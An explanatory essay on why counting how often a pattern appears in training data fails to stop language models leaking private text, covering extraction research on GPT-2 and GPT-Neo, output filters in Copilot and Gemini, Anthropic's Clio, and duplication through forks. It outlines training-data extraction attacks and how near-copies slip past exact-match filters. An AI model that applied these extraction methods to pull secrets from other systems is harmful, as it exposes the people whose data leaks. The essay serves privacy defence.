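# Why frequency thresholds fail to protect training data

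## What a frequency threshold is and what it is meant to prevent

A frequency threshold is a rule that lets a system release a pattern from its underlying data only if the pattern occurs there at least N times. The pattern might be a run of words, a fragment of code, or a topic that people raise with a chatbot. Companies adopt such rules to prevent training data leakage, in which a model, or another system built on user data, reveals something specific to that data, such as a customer's phone number or a sentence from one employee's email. The rationale is that a pattern shared by many sources isn't specific to any one of them, so releasing it doesn't expose anyone.

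### How a language model leaks its training text

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To write, it picks a likely token, appends it and repeats. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives the tokens in the training documents as high a probability as possible. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that the best solution to that task, taken literally, is to memorize which token follows every prefix in the training set.

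Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2 had memorized some of its training text. Many people had assumed that large models didn't do this, because developers trained them on enormous datasets, often in a single pass, and the models predicted new text almost as well as training text. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of web pages, and its error on training text was only about 10% below its error on new text. The researchers generated many samples from the model, ranked them by several measures of abnormally high probability, and selected 1,800 candidates. More than 600 were word-for-word training text. One sample contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. Some of the recovered strings occurred in only one training document.

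The averages were accurate but gave no protection. A model can treat nearly all of its training text like any other text and still store a few passages exactly, and the average error will not reveal them.

Researchers use separate terms for storing a passage and revealing it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) defines memorization as a model assigning an unusually high probability to a specific training sequence, which indicates that its parameters encode information about that sequence. The baseline is the probability of comparable text that the model never saw. Without this comparison, a good guess can easily be mistaken for memorization. Cooper and colleagues used a published method for getting a model to output a known sentence, and Llama 2 13B produced a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. With the same method, the model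 also produced a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after its training data ended. The model may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but the output alone could not show that it had.

Extraction, a narrower term, means getting the model to output memorized text. A model can memorize a sequence that no prompt reliably makes it output, so a failed extraction attempt does not show that the sequence is absent.

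Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Carlini and colleagues rank it as the least revealing kind of attack, since the attacker must already have the text and learns only whether it was included. That can still be useful to an attacker who has a list of plausible passwords for a company's database and wants to know which of them appeared in the company's code.

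### Why a count is an attractive test

Any useful language model will reproduce some of its training text. *Training Data Leakage Analysis in Language Models* (Inan, Ramadan and colleagues, 2021), a Microsoft study, notes that if a model trained on users' private writing predicts anything well, it will correctly predict some of what those users wrote. A privacy rule therefore has to separate the text a model should have learned from the text it should not reveal.

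In an example from Carlini and colleagues, GPT-2 continued "My address is 1 Main Street, San Francisco CA" with 94107, a correct postcode for the city. The model had in some sense memorized this from its training data, as it does the spelling of words, but nobody would call either a breach. Both are harmless, apparently because a great many documents contain them.

Inan and colleagues say that a sequence many users wrote has "plausible deniability", because the model could have learned it from any of them. In their hypothetical example, the words "very much" occur ten times in the training data, spread over the writing of five users. If the model suggests "very much" to a stranger, the suggestion doesn't single out any of the five.

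Counting also takes little work. Nobody has to judge whether a string of digits is a phone number or a part number, or whether a name belongs to a private person. Most other ways of finding sensitive text require a person or a model to interpret the text first. The same counting code works for Portuguese and for Python, an auditor can rerun it, and a manager who wants more caution can raise N.

Researchers have built the same intuition into their measure of harm. Carlini and colleagues wanted to set the worrying kind of memorization apart from the learning of spellings, and they did it with a definition in two steps. A string $s$ is extractable from a model $f_\theta$ if some prefix $c$ exists for which $s$ is the model's most likely continuation among strings of the same length:

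$$s = \arg\max_{s' :\, |s'| = |s|} f_\theta(s' \mid c)$$

Finding the single most likely long string is computationally hopeless, so in practice they substitute whatever the model generates under an ordinary sampling method. The second step adds the count. The string $s$ is *k-eidetic memorized* (after eidetic, or photographic, memory) if it is extractable and occurs in at most $k$ examples of the training set $X$:

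$$|\{x \in X : s \subseteq x\}| \le k$$

Carlini and colleagues treat each document as one example. They count the documents that contain a string and ignore repetition within a document, so a key that appears sixty times in one file still has a count of 1. The smaller the $k$ for which the definition holds, the stronger the memorization and, in their view, the more likely the harm, though they name no value at which harm begins. They also consider memorizing longer strings worse than memorizing shorter ones.

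A frequency threshold uses this scale to decide what a system may output. The system counts the training documents that contain each string and blocks any string found in fewer than N of them, so it never emits a string that is k-eidetic memorized for any $k$ below N. An engineer could verify this property. But relying on the rule to protect privacy means going from "rare text is more likely to be private" to "common text is not private", and the definition does not support that step. Carlini and colleagues warn against it, noting that privacy harms can arise even when a model memorizes nothing with a small $k$. They focused on small $k$ because it makes an extraction attack more impressive. The harms they have in mind include the reuse of information outside the setting for which somebody shared it. For example, a chatbot that recites someone's phone number in an unrelated conversation wrongs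 that person, even if they had posted the number publicly as the contact for a software project.

Which count the rule uses also matters. Inan and colleagues record both the total number of times each sequence occurs and the number of distinct users who wrote it, and the two can differ greatly. In their Reddit data, one removal notice has a total count of 5,377 but a user count of 1, because a single automated account posted it every time.

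### The rule in use

The best-known relative of the frequency threshold is k-anonymity, a standard for releasing records about people that requires every released record to be indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others on the attributes that could identify someone. Google's privacy pages give the example of a dataset in which k is 50 and the attribute is the postcode, so every person shares a postcode with at least 49 others. Google describes k-anonymity as one of its techniques for anonymising data, and mentions the auto-completion of search queries as a feature it builds by analysing anonymised data. It does not state there that auto-completion itself relies on k-anonymity, and it gives no k for it, so the page is weak support for citing Google as a precedent for a particular N.

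Google acknowledges that the technique can fail to protect people when everyone in a group shares the same sensitive value. If all fifty people in a group searched for flu symptoms, an observer who knows that a neighbour is in the group knows what the neighbour searched for, even without being able to tell who made which search. Google describes a remedy called l-diversity, which requires some variety in the sensitive values within each group.

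To reduce the number of correct predictions a reviewer would have to inspect, Inan and colleagues proposed setting aside every sequence that the model completes correctly for at least p different users. They called this "reminiscent of k-anonymity", but added in a footnote that k-anonymity is still substantially more powerful, because the contexts around a shared sequence will probably differ. For example, two people may have written the same phrase in otherwise unrelated emails.

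Anthropic applies a frequency threshold to topics in Clio, a tool that lets the company study how people use its Claude models without having staff read the conversations. A model summarises each conversation, an algorithm groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model then writes a title and description for each cluster. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explained that the tool discards any cluster that falls below a minimum number of distinct accounts or a minimum number of conversations, but they did not give either number when they stated the rule. Anthropic's announcement, *Clio* (2024), said the tool excludes low-frequency topics because they "might be specific to individuals". The company's idea of private information also covers small groups and organisations, such as a business with 15 employees.

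The threshold is one of four layers in Clio. The others are instructions to leave out private details when summarising conversations, the same instructions when describing clusters, and a final check in which a model removes any cluster description that still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues relied on layers because they found formal guarantees such as k-anonymity and differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect an output) hard to apply to free-form text. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the cluster descriptions. These results are good, but they don't show how much of the final drop came from counting accounts, because the threshold operates alongside another round of summarising between the second and third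 measurements.

Anthropic turns the threshold off when it uses Clio to look for abuse, because staff then want to find individual accounts. This is decent evidence that the threshold hides individuals in ordinary use.

The tool is now called Anthropic Insights, and in the spring of 2026 Anthropic (2026) used it to run studies for three outside research groups, on roughly 250,000 conversations each. The minimums on accounts and conversations still apply, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). The company decided to raise them substantially after privacy testers at Imperial College London recognised a popular open-source project from the wording of one cluster, although they could not connect it to any person. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that included the minimum cluster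 size.

Text suggestion is the use closest to a code assistant. Gmail's Smart Compose suggests the rest of a sentence while someone types an email, and Google trained it on emails that users had written, including about 8 billion in English. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gmail Smart Compose*, reported extensive testing to ensure that the model memorized "only common phrases used by multiple users", but did not say how many users count as "multiple". Their standard applies to what the trained model has memorized, whereas Anthropic's rule applies to finished clusters before they are output. Before training, Chen, Lee and colleagues also replaced infrequent words, personal names, web addresses and phone numbers with placeholders, and limited the English vocabulary to the 50,000 most frequent words. This vocabulary limit is also a frequency threshold, but it applies only to single words,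 so a sequence of common words that only one person ever wrote can still get through.

For each user, Google also trains a small extra model on that user's own sent mail and blends its predictions with those of Smart Compose's shared model. Smart Compose can then suggest a rare phrase, such as a project name that only one person uses, to that person without revealing it to anyone else.

### A password and forty forks

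Suppose a company offers a code assistant, a model that completes code as a programmer types, and has trained it on many customers' repositories. A repository is a project's code and the history of its changes. To reassure customers, the company adopts a threshold of N = 10, which means the assistant may output a piece of code only if it occurs in at least ten sources.

A developer at one customer saved a file containing the password to the firm's database in a repository. Other programmers then forked the repository 40 times, each time making a complete copy, including the password, that they could modify. The password now appears in 41 repositories, although only one person chose it.

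The password appears in 41 repositories, 31 more than the threshold requires. If each repository is one training example and some prompt makes the model output the password, then the password is k-eidetic memorized only for $k$ of 41 or more. Carlini and colleagues would expect less harm at such a high $k$, but exposing the password could still harm the firm whose database it opens.

Whoever has to approve or reject the company's rule needs answers to four questions.

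- What does the rule count? It could be the password alone, the line of code that contains it, or that line with any spacing and any variable name. The company must also decide whether the check runs on the training data or on the assistant's output.
- Whose copies count as separate sources? The 41 repositories may belong to 41 accounts, to a handful of firms, or to a single team.
- Who might attack the rule, and with what means? A curious customer who types the start of a configuration file can do less than someone who can also create repositories and wait for the next round of training.
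- What has the company promised? "We do not output code found in fewer than ten sources" is a statement about a counting procedure. "The assistant will not reveal your secrets" is a statement about every customer, including the one with the password.

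## Deciding what counts as a pattern and where the rule is enforced

A trained language model's parameters don't record how many documents contained a given string or who wrote them. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) found that models predict a run of tokens more confidently if it occurs more often in the training data. But nobody can work out a count from that confidence, since GPT-2 had memorized even some strings that appeared in only one document. The company with the code assistant therefore has to keep a separate index of its training data and check text against it, either before training or after the model has generated something.

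### Before training or after generation

A training data filter deletes patterns whose count is below N before the model trains on them. The company still has each document's records at that point, such as the account that uploaded it and whether the repository is a fork, so it can count people rather than files. A model can't memorize a string if neither the string nor anything close to it was in the data, and this protection holds even against someone who has the model's parameters. Gmail's vocabulary limit was a filter of this kind. But nobody knows before training which strings a model will memorize, so the filter also deletes much rare text that would never have leaked. If the company later wants to raise N from 10 to 20, it has to pay for another training run.

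An output filter is a check outside the model that blocks or allows a text before the user sees it. It only has to handle text the model generates, and the company can change N in an afternoon. But if a line matches one customer's file, the filter can't tell from the generated text alone whether the model memorized it or the match is a coincidence. The secret also stays in the model, where anyone who gets around the filter may reach it.

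A block can reveal that the text matched something in the index. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) observed that Google's Gemini 1.5 sometimes returned a "RECITATION" error and that OpenAI's models occasionally stopped mid-sentence. They concluded that such mechanisms don't catch every reproduction, and cited earlier work on attacks that exploit such visible side effects.

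### How a lookup works

Most of these checks work on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. One way to count them is to list every position in the training text and sort the list alphabetically by the text that begins at each position. All occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other in the list, so a program can find the first and last by binary search and calculate the count from their places in the list.

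Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) used such an index in *OLMoTrace* to search the training data of the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo models, which contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. OLMoTrace takes about 4.5 seconds to trace a response of about 460 tokens and shows the documents that contain each matching passage. An engineer could look up who wrote those documents, which a count alone would not allow. But the index is a searchable copy of the training data, secrets included, and Liu and colleagues warn that the tool could make personal information in the data easier to find.

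A Bloom filter takes far less space, but it only answers yes or no. It is a long row of bits, all 0 at first. To store an n-gram, a program runs it through several hash functions, each of which turns it into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an n-gram, the program checks the same positions. If any bit is 0, nobody stored that n-gram. If all of them are 1, somebody probably did, though other n-grams may have set those bits by coincidence. For $M$ distinct n-grams and a false positive rate $p$, the row needs

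$$m = \left\lceil \frac{-M \ln p}{(\ln 2)^2} \right\rceil$$

bits. At a rate of 1%, that is just under 10 bits per n-gram, however long the n-gram is. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter of 1.6 gigabytes for the Pile, a public dataset of about 800 gigabytes. Because the filter holds no counts, someone has to fix N before building it.

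The false positives matter more for a frequency threshold than they did for Ippolito and colleagues, whose filter blocked whatever it found, so an error only blocked a harmless phrase. If the company instead stores its common patterns in a Bloom filter and releases only those, then at a 1% error rate about one rare pattern in a hundred will pass as common. Storing and blocking the rare patterns would make the errors harmless again, but it would take a larger filter because there are many more rare patterns than common ones. Ippolito and colleagues calculated that a filter for every 10-gram in the Pile, not only the repeated ones, would need 40.5 gigabytes.

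According to GitHub's documentation, the output filter in GitHub Copilot, a widely used code assistant, compares a potential suggestion and the surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, with an index of every public repository on GitHub.com. The customer decides whether Copilot discards a match or shows it with a reference to its source. When GitHub (2023) announced the feature, it said that there were billions of files to index and that 10 to 20 milliseconds were available for each lookup. The index leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months. The check also doesn't cover suggestions that a programmer has altered.

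GitHub designed Copilot's filter for licensing and attribution, so it flags code that it finds in public repositories, whereas a frequency threshold releases code that appears often enough. Fewer than 1% of suggestions match public code, but GitHub reported that the matches frequently appear in dozens or hundreds of repositories. A threshold of N = 10 would release all of those. Copilot's filter wouldn't catch the database password either if the customer's repository and its forks are private, because the index doesn't contain them.

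### Too short and too long

Suppose one customer's code contains the phone number 202-555-0147, and the rule counts groups of digits. Only 1,000 three-digit groups and 10,000 four-digit groups exist, so in any large dataset 202, 555 and 0147 each turn up in far more than ten sources. All three pass, and the assistant prints them in order. The complete number is one of ten billion possibilities and may belong to a single person. For a string $s$ made up of pieces $s_1, \dots, s_j$,

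$$\text{count}(s) \le \min_i \, \text{count}(s_i)$$

where each count is the number of sources that contain the string. A rule that checks only the pieces would need the inequality to run the other way. A random password has the same problem, since a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, will usually cut it into fragments of a few characters that are common on their own.

Longer patterns solve this, but then hardly anything passes. Merrill and colleagues took Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's collection date and looked up their n-grams in the 334-billion-token Pile. Only 5% of the two-token patterns were missing, compared with 98% of the ten-token patterns and essentially all of the hundred-token ones. In text generated by Pythia-12B, an open model trained on the Pile, 93% of the ten-token patterns were missing. When the model always chose its most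 likely next token, 69% were still missing.

These patterns have a count of zero, so the share with a count below ten must be higher. Code is more repetitive than Reddit posts, so the figures for a code assistant would probably be lower. But a rule requiring ten sources for every ten-token pattern would still block most of what the assistant writes, and much of what remained would be boilerplate. The long passages that Pythia reproduced include part of the Apache licence, which occurs 45,000 times in the Pile, and a block of Linux import statements, which occurs 213,000 times.

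An engineer could respond to these numbers by loosening the rule to block a pattern only if its count is between 1 and 9. This would restore the assistant's usefulness, but it would also let through private text with a single token changed, because that change turns a count of 1 into 0. The looser rule treats text with a count of zero as belonging to no one, since it occurs nowhere in the data, so it would allow a customer's private function with one variable renamed.

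No single string length separates common text from private text. Aerni and colleagues gave chatbots ordinary writing tasks and compared the output with 10 terabytes of web text. Almost every answer contained a 30-character string from the web, about 2.5% contained one of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Some 50-character matches were stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", while others, including a fragment about the frequency of microwaves, appeared on only a handful of web pages.

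### What exact matching lets through

Ippolito and colleagues tested how much protection a perfect exact-match filter would give. At each step, their filter checks whether the next token would complete a 10-gram that occurs ten or more times in the training data. If it would, the filter sets that token's probability to zero and the model picks another. They tested it on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, using prompts from the training data. The filter reduced the number of passages that the 6-billion-parameter model completed word for word from more than 12,000 to four.

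All four occurred fewer than ten times in the training data, so they weren't in the filter. Ippolito and colleagues had also used a threshold of 10, as the company did, but they blocked the common patterns because text with many copies is most likely to be memorized. The company would release the patterns they blocked. Their choice looks safer for the forked password.

The filter did much less against near-copies. When the researchers blocked the exact wording, the model often produced the same passage with a different spelling, changed punctuation or a synonym. In 2022, Copilot's filter let through similar near-copies, some in response to ordinary prompts. To see how much exact matching misses, the researchers also counted outputs that shared most of their short word sequences with the original. In the worst case, including these outputs doubled the memorization they measured in unfiltered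 models. They warned that their cut-off for a near-copy could be too strict or too loose, so the doubling is a rough figure.

The same experiments show that a filter with a fixed length can block harmless text. It blocked "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog". In a set of summaries of US bills, it would have interfered with 89% of the human-written reference summaries, mostly because of the names of statutes. In a Russian test set, the figure was over 99%. GPT-Neo's tokenizer was designed around English and cuts Russian words into many more pieces, so ten tokens of Russian may be only two or three words. A company that serves several languages, or several programming languages, can't assume that one value of n means the same thing in all of them.

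### Removing the text and training again

A company could try to prevent near-copies in a model's output by deleting the text before training. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with GPT-2's architecture, from 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The smallest model did so for about 77,000 documents and the largest for about 176,000. The researchers deleted these 50-token sequences from the data, trained new models from scratch and repeated the test.

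After deletion of only exact 50-token matches, the new models still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. Deleting every 50-token window that shared even one 5-gram with a listed sequence reduced the figure to about 1%. Both results were fairly stable across model sizes. Exact deletion kept 99.95% of the training tokens and deletion by 10-grams kept 98.4%, but deletion by 5-grams kept only 69%. A company that wanted the 1% result would have to throw away almost a third of its data to remove sequences that made up a tiny part of it.

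The researchers searched the training data for the sources of a few of these completions, chosen at random, and found near-duplicates in every case. One model completed a version of the opening of the US Declaration of Independence that reads "all men (and women)". That version was no longer in the data, but the ordinary one presumably was. Many other completions came from websites that print the same page for thousands of surnames or study guides and change only the name. Some sequences survived because the data still contained pieces of them that were shorter than the length the filter checked.

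Other completions involved no leak. With the 5-gram filter, most of the remaining completions were sequences anyone could continue, such as the ten times table, the alphabet, or a list of US states in order. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving the same prompts to GPT-2 XL and to a model trained on separate web pages. The stricter the filter, the more often these models produced the same completions. They called this generalisation and found no case of a model recreating a distinctive text without related text to draw on.

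The 40% mixes near-copies, website templates and predictable sequences, so it isn't a leak rate for secrets. A random password would never be among the predictable sequences. The result does show that deleting every exact copy of a string from the data is weak evidence that the model can't produce it. A frequency threshold would delete less than this experiment did, because it keeps every string that appears at least N times.

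Liu and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose recent texts that the models could hardly have seen, including a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles and a Google blog post about a quantum chip. They made up to 2,000 altered versions of each text, none of which shared an n-gram of the chosen length with the original. They then fine-tuned existing models on these versions, meaning they trained the models a little further. Many of the models could then reproduce the original exactly or almost exactly, sometimes after only a few training steps, and larger models generally did better. One way of altering the text mostly failed, and the researchers didn't achieve the effect with naturally occurring data. Even so, a training data filter that checked for n-grams of that length from the original would have passed all the altered versions.

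### Code that does the same thing in different words

For a code assistant, the rule has to deal with more than near-copies. Software researchers divide copied code into four types. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo et al., 2026) lists them as code that differs only in layout and comments, code with renamed variables, code with some statements changed, and code that does the same job in a different way. Whoever writes the rule has to decide how far down this list two fragments still count as one pattern.

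Changes in layout are easy to handle. Winnowing, a standard method for detecting plagiarism, strips out spaces and comments, hashes short overlapping runs of characters, and keeps a sample of the hashes as a fingerprint. Renamed variables are harder because they change many of the hashes. Gurioli and colleagues trained a model to give similar code fragments similar lists of numbers, and used it to find 100 candidates for Winnowing to rank. In a collection of 100,000 snippets with some names replaced, the combination matched Winnowing alone on 30-token fragments and beat it by up to 5.4% on longer ones. They left out heavier rewrites because a rewritten fragment may derive from one source or many, which leaves no correct answer to check against.

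Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) studied those rewrites in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*. They gave four open models the opening line of a function from the training data, along with the code before it, and had each model write the rest. An AI agent then ran the original and the model's version on about ten inputs. The researchers counted a function as functionally memorized if at least 80% of the results matched, the text was clearly different, and a comparison model that hadn't trained on that data failed to reproduce the behaviour. In one case, the model wrote a completely restructured function with the original's fixed values for particular cities, while the comparison model wrote something unrelated.

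Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met this definition, depending on the model and the programming language. The researchers had selected functions whose logic an owner might want to protect, so the rate is a poor guide to code in general. For the largest model, comparing text would have missed 92% of the functions the agent flagged. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may reflect good programming rather than memory, because the comparison models also lacked other training data and may have been weaker programmers.

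Meeus and colleagues found that functionally memorized Python functions had on average fewer than one near-duplicate in wording but about 83 in meaning. With N = 10, such a function would be rare under a rule that counts matching text but common under one that counts matching meaning. Neither count shows how many people wrote the 83 versions. Counting by behaviour is also far too slow for an output filter at present, since the agent needed two to five minutes per function and Copilot has a few hundredths of a second. Measures of meaning that need less computation also have limits. In slides for a conference talk, *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, Liu (2025) dismissed comparing texts by lists of numbers that represent their meaning, because this would take too much computation for trillions of tokens. A language model acting as judge caught 68% of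 the cases that Meeus and colleagues had confirmed by running the code, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

A password is simpler, because it doesn't open the database if one character is wrong. The company could reasonably make the complete password the pattern and ignore the code around it. The count is then 41, so the rule releases the password. Shorter patterns can only raise the count. A longer pattern, such as the whole configuration file, would lower it if enough of the forks contained edits to that file. The count might even fall below 10, but only by luck.

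## Counting independent sources instead of copies

The password's count of 41 is accurate, but it measures how often people copied a repository. A pattern is unlikely to be one person's secret if ten people came up with it separately, but it may well be if one person wrote it and forty others copied it. A frequency threshold therefore has to count independent sources, meaning people or organisations that produced the pattern without copying it from a source already counted, but training data rarely records who copied from whom.

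### How one source becomes many

Each fork of a project adds one to the repository count of every line in it. *Deforking the World of Code* (Mockus, 2026) studies a collection that aims to cover all public version-controlled code. Grouping repositories that share history reduced 268.9 million repositories to between 190 and 205 million projects, depending on how the method handled boilerplate. In a sample of developers, the average number of contributions fell from 89.6 repositories to 38.2 projects per person. The median fell from 2 repositories to 1 project, so most of the inflation comes from a small share of developers.

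Programmers also copy other people's libraries into their own projects, which they call vendoring. The toolkit Qt contains a copy of the browser Chromium, and the Linux distribution Debian contains a copy of Qt. In *DéjàVu*, Lopes, Maj and colleagues (2017) left out forks and still found only 85 million distinct files among 428 million on GitHub. They found that the share of duplicates was 94% for JavaScript, 73% for C++, 71% for Python and 40% for Java. In JavaScript, the main cause was a folder of downloaded libraries. Only 6% of projects had uploaded it, but it accounted for almost 70% of the files.

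In a newer study covering far more code, *Beyond Dependencies*, Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus (2024) merged forks and then looked for identical files in about 108 million projects. They found nearly 24 billion copies, and 80% of projects contained at least one copied file. Only 6.9% of file versions had spread beyond their original project, but those had reached more than 20 other projects on average. A few very popular files may account for much of that average. Even so, one person's file can easily pass a threshold of N = 10 in a dataset without forks.

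Prose is copied in similar ways. A news agency sends out a story, and thirty newspapers publish the same paragraph about a private person's illness on their websites. An email program pastes earlier messages into each reply, so a sentence that one person wrote ends up in the sent mail of everyone who answered. Unless someone removes the quoted text first, a count of distinct users will include all of them as authors of that sentence.

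Leaks are worse because each repost increases both the harm and the count. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, point out that text on the open web may include leaked emails, pasted private conversations and doxxing (publishing someone's personal details to expose them to harassment). If twelve accounts post a woman's home address to intimidate her, the address passes a threshold of 10 and loses the protection it would have had if only one account had posted it.

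Counting accounts also assumes that each person has only one. Git, the system most programmers use to record changes, labels each change with a name and an email address, and people use different ones at work, at home and on a new laptop. Fry and Dey (2020), in *A Dataset and an Approach for Identity Resolution*, examined 38 million such labels and concluded that 14.8 million of them belonged to 5.4 million developers. The collection later grew to 106.8 million labels, which Mockus (2026), in *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code*, reduced to 62.7 million identities. Many people can also share one label, since thousands of strangers sign their work "root@localhost".

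On hand-checked pairs of labels, 88% of the merges in Mockus's map were correct, and the map found 70% of the pairs that belonged together. Missed pairs are the more dangerous error for a frequency threshold, because counting one person as two can push a secret over the threshold. A wrong merge counts two people as one, which at worst blocks something harmless. Mockus worked hard to avoid wrong merges because an earlier map had fused about three million identities into one, making studies of individual developers meaningless. A company that cares mainly about secrecy should accept more wrong merges in order to miss fewer pairs.

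Even a perfect list of real people would not protect secrets that a group shares. Brown and colleagues give the example of a company credit card whose number more than a hundred employees know. Each of them may type it from memory, so no copied file reveals the connection. A family's alarm code might appear in the messages of four relatives, too few to pass a threshold of N = 10 but enough to pass a threshold of 3. In another of their examples, an employee of the energy company Enron emailed his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance. His wife wrote none of the emails, so a count of authors would not include her, although she is the person a leak would harm.

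### Forty-one copies, counted five ways

Suppose each of the 41 repositories contains one copy of the file with the password. Some programmers made several forks, so the repositories belong to 23 accounts. Those accounts belong to the customer and two of its contractors.

| What the company counts | Count | Passes N = 10? | Data the count requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 41 | Yes | The text alone |
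| Repositories | 41 | Yes | The repository each file came from |
| Accounts | 23 | Yes | The owner of each repository |
| Original authors | 1 | No | A fork graph, the commit history, and a way to match several identities to one person |
| Companies | 3 | No | The organisation behind each account |

The company would release the password if it used the counts that need the least data. To reduce the count from 41 to 1, it needs a fork graph, which is a record of which repositories descend from which. *Forking Without Clicking* (2020) distinguishes forks that the hosting platform has on record, repositories that share a commit (a saved change to a project), and repositories that have had the same root directory at some point.

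GitHub's own record of forks is easy to use but incomplete, because anyone can download a repository and upload it again under a new name without pressing the fork button. In *A Dataset for GitHub Repository Deduplication*, Spinellis, Kotti and Mockus (2020) listed 10.6 million GitHub projects that were copies of others, and they treated re-uploading as an alternative to official forking.

Shared commits reveal most of these copies. Git identifies each commit by a hash that depends on its content and on everything before it, so two repositories with the same commit almost certainly have a common origin, even on different platforms. Mockus found that 5.53% of fork families had members on more than one platform. When a repository and its declared fork were both in the collection, the method put them in the same family 99% of the time. This test can't measure how often the method joins unrelated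 projects, because GitHub keeps no list of repositories that are not forks. Such errors do happen. Before Mockus limited the influence of boilerplate commits, the largest family contained 443,010 repositories.

The method fails if a programmer copies the files into an empty repository and commits them afresh. The new commit has a new hash and names the programmer as author, so the password now appears to have two authors. The company could instead compare the files themselves and credit the earliest copy, but finding that copy requires a very complete history. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) checked the recorded origins of files in The Stack v2, a large public dataset for training code models. They found a different origin for 67% of the files that had spread to several projects.

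The company has an advantage over these researchers with its own customers' code, because it has contracts and knows which customer supplied each repository. Counting companies may therefore be the easiest way to block the password. But the count is 3 only because few firms worked on the project. If twelve firms had shared it as a joint venture, the password would pass the threshold. Counting authors would still block the password in that case, but would release the credit card number that a hundred employees typed.

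The sensible rule requires both, so a pattern needs at least ten original authors at ten different companies. This blocks the password and the card number, but it assumes that the company recognises edited copies as copies and that nobody has opened accounts to raise the count.

### A discount for related sources

Many sources that aren't copies are still only partly independent. Two programmers at different firms may have followed the same tutorial, or one may have once worked at the other's firm and kept some habits from there. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for a similar problem. People in the same household tend to give similar answers, so 41 interviews in a few households provide less information than 41 interviews with people who don't know each other.

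Suppose each of $n$ answers has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of answers has correlation $r$. The variance of their average is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\,r\bigr)$$

An average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent answers would have variance $\sigma^2 / n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective count:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

If the sources are independent, $r$ is 0 and the effective count is $n$. If they are all copies of one source, as with the forks, $r$ is 1 and the effective count is 1. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, 41 sources have an effective count of 41 / (1 + 40 × 0.1), or 8.2, which is below the threshold of 10. Adding more sources of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective count always stays below $1/r$, which is 10 here. With 400 sources, it is about 9.8. Raising N on the raw count therefore does little to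 correct for correlation.

The formula can help us think about the problem, but it guarantees nothing. It describes how precise an average is, which has no fixed relation to whether a text is secret. It also assumes the same correlation between every pair of sources, but real sources are clustered in groups such as teams and firms. The worst problem is that nobody can measure $r$ for a particular password, so a company could choose whatever value lets the pattern pass the threshold.

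### What Copilot recited

The best-known evidence that code models repeat only common text comes from GitHub's 2021 study of Copilot. Nearly 300 employees used the assistant in their daily work during an internal trial, and a GitHub engineer then searched 453,780 of its Python suggestions for passages from the training code. A match had to be at least 60 "words" long, with each bracket or punctuation mark counting as a word. An average line of code has about ten of these words.

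This left 473 suggestions, which the engineer cut to 185 by removing near-repeats, then sorted by hand, setting aside 144 that didn't seem like quotations, such as long repetitive sequences, the Greek alphabet, and the standard way of doing some common task. The study called the remaining 41 recitations, about one for every ten weeks that a person used Copilot.

All 41 recitations appeared in at least 10 files, and 35 appeared in more than 100. In one case Copilot suggested starting an empty file with the GNU General Public License, which appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data. Because Copilot was trained on each file only once, GitHub reasoned that a snippet must occur in many files before the model memorizes it. It concluded that Copilot rarely quotes, and that when it does, it "mostly quotes code that everybody quotes".

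That is a fair summary of what Copilot did for those employees, but they were writing software, not trying to extract secrets. The search also had a 60-word minimum, so if Copilot had suggested a line containing someone's database password, the search would have discarded it unless the code around it also matched.

The study is also awkward evidence for a threshold. With N = 10, a rule that counts files would have released all 41 recitations.

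A file count also does not show how many people wrote something. Given how much copying Lopes and colleagues found, a passage in 100 files could easily have one author. One of the recitations came almost directly from coursework for a robotics class, which people had uploaded in different variations. It may have looked common because the students started from the same material. GitHub reported the number of matching files for each recitation but did not trace who wrote them.

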